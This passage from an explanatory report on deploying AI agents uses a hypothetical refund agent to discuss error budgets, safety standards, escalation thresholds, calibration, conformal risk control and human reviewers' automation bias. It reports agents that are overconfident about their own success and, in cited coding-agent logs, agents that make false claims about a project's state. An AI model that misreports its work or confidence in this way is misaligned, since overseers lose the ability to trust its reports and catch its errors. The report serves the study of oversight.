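The table assumes that staff never leak the records. If they had the same access and leaked at the same rate, their cost would rise to $244,000 and the agent would be cheaper again. The shop should still remove the access from both staff and the agent, because it costs $200,000 a month and neither needs it.

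An average also doesn't show how unevenly losses arrive. The shop's leaks would cost it an average of $200,000 a month, but it would lose nothing in about nine months out of ten and $2 million at once in the other, which might bankrupt it. Insurers charge for this risk. The premium that Xu and colleagues propose is the expected loss with a margin, plus a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. In its worst 5% of months, the shop would lose at least $2 million.

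### Ceilings on severe harm

Aviation engineers avoid weighing deaths against savings by setting a maximum probability for each level of harm. The table below follows the guidance for large aircraft in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
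| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

For the worst category, the guidance requires both a low calculated probability and that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The FAA generally regards calculations alone as insufficient, because the estimates behind them are uncertain. By analogy, the shop's original set-up would fail the single-failure requirement however rare the leak was, because one wrong action by the agent could expose every customer.

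Industrial engineers start from the risk society will tolerate and work backwards. Their main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. In an example from the standard's publisher, IEC (2022), a hazard would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A safety function that cuts the risk 80-fold reduces this to one death in about 800 years.

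The standard groups such functions into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 reduces risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and level 4 by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. For functions whose failures are measured per hour, level 4 means between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion, according to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

A safety integrity level applies to a particular safety function, such as a valve that opens within two seconds when the pressure gets too high. The machinery the valve protects does not need to be as reliable. Similarly, if the shop expects a leak every ten months but would accept only one a century, it needs a 120-fold reduction in risk, and the deployer can look for that reduction in a simple access rule outside the agent.

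### Why agents cannot be certified this way yet

Language-model agents are far from meeting these standards. In a typical test, an agent attempts tens or hundreds of tasks and makes errors in several per cent of them or more, so such tests cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

More testing would not be enough, because agents don't fail the way worn-out parts do. IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from how parts degrade, from systematic failures, which are built in through faulty software or specifications. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which the specification was the main cause of 44%. An agent's instructions deliberately leave steps open, so an assessor has no full specification to check the agent against.

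Aircraft software is also too complex to test in every possible state. The FAA's guidance therefore lets developers use a method called development assurance, in which they identify all the requirements, validate them and verify that the design meets them. The more severe a failure could be, the more rigorous this work has to be. But developers train a language model on examples instead of designing its behaviour requirement by requirement. They cannot yet trace a particular decision back to a part of the design that an assessor could approve.

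Aviation regulators have started with AI that assists people. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a proposal from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, that covers AI assistance and collaboration between people and AI. EASA discusses more autonomous systems, including some that run with no person present, in a draft concept paper it calls a "vector of exploration". In a 2026 paper, EASA says that if people rely on an AI tool in safety-related work without verifying its output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

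A deployer can still use the method without adopting the numbers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a pilot to live work. They also note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own.

An organisation that has set a limit on severe harm still has to decide how many ordinary mistakes to accept. The shop can rule out leaks of customer records and still not know whether 200 wrong refunds a month is too many.

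### Error budgets

Google developed error budgets to settle arguments between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the engineers who keep its services running. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully. A service that gets 2.5 million requests a day then has an error budget of 250 failures a day. Monitoring software counts the failures, and developers can keep releasing changes as long as budget remains. Google tries not to beat its targets by much, because extra reliability costs money and slows down improvements.

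*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an online game with a target of 99.9% successful requests, which allows 1,000 errors per million. If the service exceeds this error budget over four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget triggers a formal review.

Under similar rules, a 98% target would give the refund agent a budget of 200 errors a month. If a new returns policy caused more than 40 errors, the shop would investigate. If the agent had made 200 errors by the 20th, the shop would put off any plan to change the model or raise the refund limit.

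The method needs changing before it suits agents. Freezing changes to a website works well because changes cause most of its failures, about 70% of outages in Thurgood's example. An agent keeps making mistakes even when nothing has changed, so a freeze would leave the refund agent wrong on 2% of requests for the rest of the month. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose budgeting for the quality of an agent's decisions and adjusting its autonomy to the remaining budget, so the agent would lose latitude as errors accumulated.

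Errors are also harder to count. A failed web page produces an error message, but a wrong refund looks like a correct one in the payment log. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures, mostly of AI systems, and classed 19 as silent, meaning that people found them through an audit, a manual review or a complaint rather than an alert. Public incidents are unusually serious, so the share may be different for everyday errors. Overpaid customers rarely complain, so an organisation that tracks its error budget through complaints would overestimate how much of it is left.

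A simple count of errors also doesn't measure their severity. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. It would fix the first fault while the app kept running, but it would consider taking the whole service down for the second.

Bajaj tries to build severity into the budget. Each use of AI gets a failure allowance per 1,000 requests: 1 for critical decisions such as credit or medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity failure as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

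If all the refund agent's errors are low-severity, its 20 errors per 1,000 requests count as 10, twice the allowance for customer service. The shop's staff would use exactly the allowance. But the weights are much too close together, because exposing the customer database would count as 3, the same as six wrong refunds, although it costs as much as 50,000 of them. Bajaj says the categories reflect practice in regulated industries but does not show how the numbers follow from the rules. Bajaj also makes a mistake in the worked example, where a credit system is said to have used 50% of its budget when the formula gives 5%. The scheme is a useful reminder to set different allowances for different jobs, but a deployer should work out its own numbers.

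### Do deployers publish their tolerances?

Deployers rarely publish the error rates they accept from agents. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* explains how the software company uses error budgets for its ordinary services, not for agents. A closer example is CallSphere, which sells voice agents and says in *Voice Agent Error Budgets* (2026) that it measures its budget in dollars and minutes as well as percentages. The source is a marketing blog, so it is weak evidence of how CallSphere's customers decide. The consultancy TCS recommends an "autonomy budget" based on regulation, reversibility and the cost of catching an error late, but suggests no figures.

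The decision is difficult partly because companies have no standard way to state what error rate they will accept. Suppliers of conventional software promise a minimum quality in a service-level agreement, a contract that sets a threshold for each measure. *AgentSLA* (2025) proposed a format for such agreements for AI agents because there was neither a standard one nor an agreed list of qualities to measure. A buyer can still write its own threshold into a contract, but will have few published examples to copy.

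### Comparing agents with people

Most organisations already tolerate errors from their staff, so their staff's error rate seems a natural limit for an agent, provided they measure both the same way. A shop that audits every refund the agent makes, but checks its staff's refunds only when someone complains, will conclude that the staff make fewer errors even if they don't.

Equal error rates can also hide different patterns of harm. Suppose the refund agent improved until it got 1% of requests wrong, the same as the staff. The staff's 100 errors might come from tiredness, distraction and misunderstandings, and fall on all kinds of customers. The agent's 100 errors might all fall on the 500 customers who paid partly by gift card, so one in five of them would get the wrong decision. If a clerk wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can try another clerk, but trying the agent again may well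 produce the same error.

Errors that share a cause can also occur together. If the refund agent's 2% error rate comes from independent mistakes, the monthly total will usually stay between about 170 and 230. But an agent that made no errors for 49 months, then got every request wrong in the 50th after a faulty update, would also average 2%, and that one month would cost $400,000. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that adding customers evens out independent mistakes but not a fault that affects every customer at once, which is why insurers worry about such faults.

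The repeated tests showed that copies of one model don't always fail identically. A developer who finds a shared fault can also fix it in every copy, while a manager may have to correct the same misunderstanding in one clerk after another. But until someone finds the fault, every copy can repeat it.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs were different.

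The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked its top quarter using a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Careful human recruiters might also have rejected some of these people, so the gap may not all be error. But the result shows how the same mistaken judgement could lead many firms to reject an applicant.

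Newer tests found the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

This matters to a deployer that wants a second model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept the same false claim:

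joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both will accept 0.5%. If the correlation is 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, both will accept 2.1%. The second model still catches most of the first one's mistakes, but more than four times as many false claims get past both models as would if their errors were independent.

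Choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation but made little consistent difference to how many false claims both models accepted. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a deployer may gain more from an accurate checker than from one in a different family. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on fixed true-or-false claims, so the exact figures may not apply to agents built on the strongest commercial models.

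### Who bears the errors

The expected-loss calculation counts only what an error costs the shop. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop's accounts may show no loss. The shop keeps the $31,000 monthly saving, while some of the harm falls on customers who gain nothing from it.

One remedy is to count harm at its full value, whoever suffers it. Suppose every error cost a customer $40 on top of the shop's own loss. The agent's monthly cost would rise to $21,000 and the staff's to $48,000, so the agent would still be cheaper overall. The shop could also compensate all 200 affected customers with $8,000 of its saving, if it could find them. Compensation works less well when the error is a missed diagnosis or a false accusation. No saving on bookkeeping could have justified the harm in the UK Post Office scandal, which Bajaj includes among the silent failures.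 Faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

A strong reply to all these objections is that refusing the agent leaves people's errors in place. The shop's staff get 100 requests wrong every month, and those customers matter as much as the ones an agent would fail. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, keeping the staff would mean 50 more wrong decisions a month than using the agent. A deployer that demanded near-perfection from the agent would be choosing those extra errors, even if nobody held the deployer responsible for them.

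The reply is weaker at the agent's actual error rate of 2%, because replacing the staff with the agent would add 100 wrong decisions a month. The case for the agent rests on its lower cost, and the shop could spend some of the saving on reducing the errors. It would cost $4,000 to have staff decide the 1,000 requests that the agent is most likely to get wrong.

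## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

The shop has to identify the requests its refund agent is most likely to get wrong before any money moves, so that staff can decide them instead. It can use the kind of action, and require the agent to ask before every deletion or large payment. It can also use the agent's uncertainty about the request, or its recent history, since an agent that has just made two mistakes may be about to make a third. A deployer can write a list of actions that need approval in an afternoon, but uncertainty and history have to be measured, and the measurements are still poor.

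### Actions that always need approval

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, but permanently deleting it is harder to justify from the same instruction. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 48 pairs of scenarios like this one. The scenarios in each pair differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the agent can undo it, or whether other people will see the result. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, chose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

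The models' behaviour changed most when the user had not requested the action. When an action was irreversible, the share of runs in which they took it fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes lowered that share by 0 to 65 points, and visibility to other people made little difference. These ranges are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs testing stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way.

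Pochampally then gave the models the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A deployer therefore learns little from asking an agent whether it would check before taking a described action. Written rules worked much better, as three of the models also faced cases that an explicit policy settled, and they followed the policy almost perfectly.

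A deployer should list the actions that need approval and enforce the list with permissions where it can, instead of trusting the agent to notice that an action is delicate. The rule applies however sure the agent is, which makes it dependable, but it also interrupts people when the agent would have been right. To decide which actions belong on the list, the deployer needs to know how much time each question takes and how much harm it prevents.

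### The cost rule

The standard answer comes from pattern recognition. If a program that sorts cases into categories can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the best policy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is greater than that penalty. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits this rule to Chow, who studied such programs in 1970.

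Chow's rule needs one more term here because human reviewers miss some errors. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the cost of a review and c the share of errors that reviewers catch. Then

expected cost of acting = p × L

expected cost of asking = r + (1 − c) × p × L

Asking is cheaper when r is less than c × p × L, which means when

p > r / (c × L)

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. Suppose a review of a refund takes six minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour, so r is $3. (*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, prices reviews the same way, from time and hourly pay.)

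| Loss per error | Share of errors reviewers catch | Ask when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 80% | 9.4% |
| $40 | 30% | 25% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 0.375% |
| $1,000 | 30% | 1% |

Poor reviewers raise the threshold for asking. If a reviewer catches only 30% of errors, each $3 question prevents less harm, so fewer questions are worth asking. Asking less often doesn't make the agent any safer, so the shop would need another way to protect itself from the agent's errors.

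The shop can use the same formula to decide when to review every request. The refund agent is wrong on 2% of requests, so if the shop knew nothing else about a request, a review would be worth its cost only if a mistake would lose more than $187.50. At a loss of $40 per mistake, reviewing all 10,000 requests would cost $30,000 a month and save $6,400. The shop could therefore require approval for any refund whose loss might exceed about $190, and use the agent's uncertainty to decide which smaller refunds to review. This assumes that the agent is wrong about large refunds as often as small ones, which the shop should check.

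It also assumes that reviewers never turn a right decision into a wrong one. If they did this to 1% of the agent's correct decisions, with the same loss per error, the threshold for a $40 loss would rise only slightly, to 10.5%. For a $1,000 loss, it would rise from 0.375% to 1.6%, because reviewers who check thousands of correct decisions would wrongly change some of them.

### Learning to defer

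A single value of c doesn't reflect that people handle some cases better than others. If the shop's clerks handle gift-card orders no better than the agent does, sending them those orders wastes $3 each time, however unsure the agent is. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as "learning to defer", which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits to Madras and colleagues. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses samples of an expert's past decisions to train one component that makes predictions and another that decides when to hand over to the expert. The system can then learn where the expert does better as well as where the model does badly.

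Later methods choose among several experts, so a shop might send suspected fraud to a specialist and a disputed delivery date to any clerk. The expert can also be a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for when a cheap model should pass a hard case to a stronger one. In its simulations, the method fails when the cheap model's estimate of its own success is badly calibrated.

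### Why calibration is not enough

The cost rule needs a value for p, and the obvious source is the agent's own confidence. If that confidence is poorly calibrated, the threshold for asking shifts. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that any consistent bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the refund agent understated its chance of error by five percentage points, it would not ask about a $40 loss until the true chance passed 14.4%.

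The shop can correct that kind of mistake from its records. If requests marked as 5% risks turn out wrong 10% of the time, it can treat a stated 5% as 10%. The estimate also doesn't have to be exact everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the cut-off is 80% confidence, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

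Poor discrimination is harder to correct. If the agent estimated a 2% chance of error on every request, it would never ask when a mistake would lose $40 and would always ask when one would lose $1,000. Adjusting the score would not help, because every request would get the same adjusted score.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form whether a deployer wants to minimise total cost, keep the error rate among unreviewed cases below a target, or make the best use of a fixed number of reviews. In each case, the deployer should rank the cases by expected loss and send the worst to a person. Only the cut-off changes, so a score that puts cases in the wrong order fails at all three aims.

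### Do agents know when they will fail?

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that agents were overconfident and only modestly able to identify their own failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

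The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts. Each success earned $1, each failure lost $1, and each model had an even chance of being able to do the work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to turn down about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, so the poor decisions came from the estimates, which an instruction to be more careful would not correct.

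Models did not reliably get better at predicting their own success as they worked. Barkan and colleagues had models re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call in a set of software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, while most of the OpenAI models got somewhat better at distinguishing the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found larger gaps on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

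| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Some of the gap may come from the test, since OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. But even if every broken task had caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would have been about 65%, still below its prediction, and Gemini's would have been far below what it predicted.

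Reviewers of finished work ranked a success above a failure in only 51% to 58% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, despite using less information, possibly because plausible-looking solutions reassured the reviewers. The samples are too small to settle that.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced overconfidence in all three models. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about equally on good and bad solutions. A simple statistical correction to the original scores gave almost perfect calibration on those tasks, but the scores remained just as weak at ranking good solutions above bad ones. For the other two models, looking for bugs seemed to improve the ranking as well. The instruction to look for bugs also roughly doubled the cost of each review, to 52 cents.

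Newer results are mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in recent models. But *Blind Spots* (2026) still found overconfidence in every model it tested on command-line tasks, ranging from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 to 41 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or the Fable models, so organisations that deploy them have to run their own tests.

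Models also differ in how much uncertainty leads them to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. They then looked for the accuracy at which each model handed over half its cases. For GPT-5-mini this was about 53%, so it often went ahead when the prediction was only slightly better than chance. For the smaller GPT-5-nano it was 91%. Swapping one for the other would greatly change the workload of an organisation's reviewers, even if the two models were equally accurate.

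Telling GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking a question raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65% to 76%, and letting it reason for longer as well raised the share to 87%. Qwen3.5-9B improved much only when it had both the ratio and the longer reasoning. After training on worked examples of how to weigh answering against asking, Qwen chose correctly nearly every time if it was given an accuracy figure. Without one, it generated its own figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Since the calculation is a single comparison, a deployer can do it in ordinary software and concentrate on improving the accuracy estimate.

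Training can also improve the estimate, within limits. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence that matched its eventual results in text-based games. The model learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but for tasks it could sometimes do, it didn't learn to recognise which attempts would fail. Such training would help the shop much more if the refund agent's errors were concentrated in gift-card orders than if they were scattered at random.

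An agent may also fail because it is sure of its method and doesn't notice that it lacks a fact. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), the data company Scale AI gave coding and database agents tasks with gaps or contradictions that emerged only after work had begun. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it showed with full information. Some never noticed the gap, some noticed it and still got the answer wrong, and others asked broad questions that didn't resolve it. Training a mid-sized model to ask better questions improved its results, even in the kind of work it had not been trained on.

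### Conformal risk control

A deployer that distrusts the agent's confidence scores can still use them by setting the threshold based on past results. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to keep the average loss on a new case below a level chosen in advance, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

For the refund agent, the steps would be as follows. The shop takes 1,000 past requests, works out the right decision for each, and records the agent's confidence. It decides that at most 1% of requests should end in a wrong decision that nobody reviewed. It then tries different cut-offs, counting an error whenever the agent would have acted alone and been wrong, and picks the one that leaves the most requests to the agent while satisfying

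(errors + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≤ 1%

This allows nine errors. The extra 1 in the numerator covers a possible mistake on the next request. With fewer than 99 past requests, the shop could not meet the condition even if the agent had made no errors.

The guarantee is an average over all requests and over all the samples that the shop might have drawn, so the error rate for gift-card orders alone could be higher than 1%, and an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too loose. It also limits errors as a share of all requests, which is easy to misread. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that operates a phone, where a separate model scores the risk of each tap or swipe. The paper describes a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions do harm, on average. But its formula counts harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including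 the ones held back. If the system held back half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it carried out could be harmful.

A deployer can aim for the stricter target, a limit on errors among the cases the agent decides alone. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must then withhold. If the agent's normal error rate is μ and the target is α, the share is at least

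(μ − α) / (1 − α)

To cut its error rate from 2% to 1%, the refund agent must hand over at least 1% of its requests, or just over 100 a month. That minimum is enough only if its confidence score perfectly separates errors from correct decisions. If the score is unrelated to whether the agent is right, no cut-off can meet the target, and people would have to decide every request. In one of Kotte's examples, a model with a 24% error rate had to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reach a 10% target.

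This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones, so shuffling the two together would make no difference. Drift breaks this assumption. After a new returns policy, a model upgrade or the first week of the Christmas rush, the 1,000 old requests no longer represent the ones coming in, and the guarantee stops holding without any warning.

Kotte tested this by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting them after each result did not fix those 14 cases, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. The models were small or fairly old, and the tasks involved extracting facts and answering questions, so the figures may not carry over to agents. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*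 (2023) describes a version of the method designed to remain valid when data drifts, and tests it on simulated data with both sudden and slow changes.

To notice drift, the shop needs fresh cases with known answers, but its ordinary reviews supply a biased set. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the same problem on social platforms, where people review only the posts that an algorithm selects. The shop should therefore also check a random sample of the refunds that the agent approved with high confidence.

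### Warning signs in recent history

A confidence score treats each decision separately, but an agent's mistakes can come in clusters. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) asked whether past incidents help to predict the next one. One of their two sources was AgentLogs, which records the work of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They took 163 sessions on five software projects from it and labelled two kinds of incident, false claims about the project and invalid actions. In one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a set-up step was missing, even though it had already read the file containing that step.

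The second source, ODCV-Bench, has 950 runs in which agents worked under conflicting goals and constraints. The researchers scored 9,017 decisions from these runs and counted 270 technical failures, such as calls to a tool that didn't exist.

For each source, two models were compared on data held back from fitting. One predicted incidents from the context alone, such as the project and how long the session had lasted. The other was a Hawkes model, a type also used for earthquake aftershocks, in which each incident raises the expected rate of further ones and the effect then fades. The Hawkes model predicted better on both sources. On AgentLogs, its score for the timing of incidents was 10.0 units of log likelihood higher (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), or roughly a 20% gain in likelihood for each of the 52 incidents in the test sessions. On ODCV-Bench, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions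 (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

This evidence is useful but thin. Only eight of the 78 AgentLogs test sessions had more than one incident, the labels are provisional, and the researchers explored the data before settling on this test. In an earlier split with 20 test incidents, the interval for the gain included zero. The result also doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, since the difficulty of a task can cause several mistakes. A supervisor should check on the agent in either case. A clean restart may be enough if earlier mistakes are causing later ones, but a person may need to take over if the task is too hard.

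An agent's history may also be a better guide to when it should stop than its own doubts. Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates partway through each task. In the GPT and Claude models, confidence usually fell as the work went on, by similar amounts whether the attempt eventually succeeded or failed. A failed tool call, by contrast, appears in the log however confident the agent is.

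Yan and colleagues also model how a supervisor should use this information. Control of a project passes back and forth between an autonomous agent and a person working with AI help. The person costs more but can check the work, which makes one incident less likely to set off others. Each handover has a fee. A learning program tested policies in a simulation, choosing how hard to check and how urgently to switch. It was scored on project quality minus the costs and the risk.

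The learned policy was quicker to give the person control after a run of incidents, and it returned control to the agent after a quiet spell. It scored better than keeping either one in charge throughout, and better than the same learning method without the record of when incidents happened. In runs that began with the agent in charge, the share of time under human control rose from 1% at the setting where each incident triggered the fewest others to 74% where it triggered the most. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the base level to 25% above it cut that share from 76% to 14%. A higher handover fee tended to keep control with whoever had it at the start.

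These percentages describe an invented project, so they are not a sound basis for planning staffing. The researchers assumed that human checking works and that the supervisor learns of every incident as it happens. Many real errors stay hidden for longer, like the silent failures that Bajaj collected. Two other learning methods gained nothing from the incident record, so the benefit may depend on the training technique. For now, a deployer can take a simpler rule from the study and pause the agent after two or three detected incidents close together, until a person has looked at the work.

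### When reviewers run out of time

Every trigger sends work to people, and the cost rule is based on the assumption that the shop can always buy more of their time at $3 a case. In practice, requests wait in a queue. Suppose one reviewer can handle ten requests an hour. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the average time until a decision is one hour divided by the difference between ten and the number of requests arriving each hour.

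| Requests arriving per hour | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours |
| 10 or more | grows without limit |

When reviewers are already busy, a small change in the threshold for asking a person can greatly change waiting times. Lykouris and Weng note that research on learning to defer classically assumed that a person answers immediately, with a fixed penalty for each referral. Their model of content moderation includes a queue and numbers of posts and reviewers that vary over time.

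Reviewers who fall behind may also start to hurry, so lowering the threshold can lead them to catch fewer errors. Suppose the shop has 125 hours of review time a month, which costs $3,750. It sends reviewers the 1,000 riskiest requests, which contain 150 of the agent's 200 errors. With enough time for each request, they catch 80% of those errors, or 120, and save $4,800. The shop then lowers the threshold and sends 2,000 requests, which contain 170 errors. Reviewers now have less than four minutes for each. If their catch rate drops to 30%, they catch 51 errors and save $2,040, less than their time costs. At that catch rate the cost rule would set the threshold at 25%, so the shop should have raised it.

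A deployer with limited reviewers should estimate how many cases they can check properly, leave some slack, and send them the cases where a review saves most, which are not always the ones most likely to go wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, reviewing a case with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 saves an expected $8, while reviewing one with a 15% chance of losing $40 saves $4.80. The deployer can also adjust the cut-off to match staffing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that managers can adjust when staff are short.

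The same paper studies many agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks a fact can search the records, get on with work that doesn't depend on it, or put a question in the queue. A successful search leaves the person free for another agent's question, but having other work to do can encourage an agent to ask sooner, which adds to the queue. A deployer that judges each agent's questions separately will miss this, because each question may look reasonable even when together they overload the person.

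The shop also needs a rule for requests that nobody reviews in time. It could let the agent issue a $40 refund, since the likely loss is small and the customer is waiting. A $1,000 refund should stay on hold until someone reviews it.

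## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes but miss many that look plausible. In two 2026 experiments with coding agents, people failed to fix 61% of hidden bugs in one and approved 86% of dangerous commands in the other. The earlier calculations for the shop may be too optimistic in assuming that staff with enough time would catch 80% of the refund agent's errors.

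The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, people are left to handle its rare failures without the practice that the routine work gave them. They become less prepared to step in as the machine improves. A clerk who decides refunds all day learns what a doubtful claim looks like. If the clerk instead checks a random sample of the refund agent's decisions, they see one error in every 50 decisions, and would see one in every 1,000 if the agent's error rate fell to 0.1%.

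Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even the first decision of the day. Approval fatigue builds up with repetition, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as a state in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

### Professionals who get wrong advice

The clearest experiments on automation bias come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice on cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

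| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the difference between the two experiments may be partly due to chance.

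Training people in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more than 12 points.

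People can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than most of them. Using the model did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its advice too little weight. If a shop tells its clerks to be suspicious of the refund agent, they may therefore make more wrong corrections as well as more right ones.

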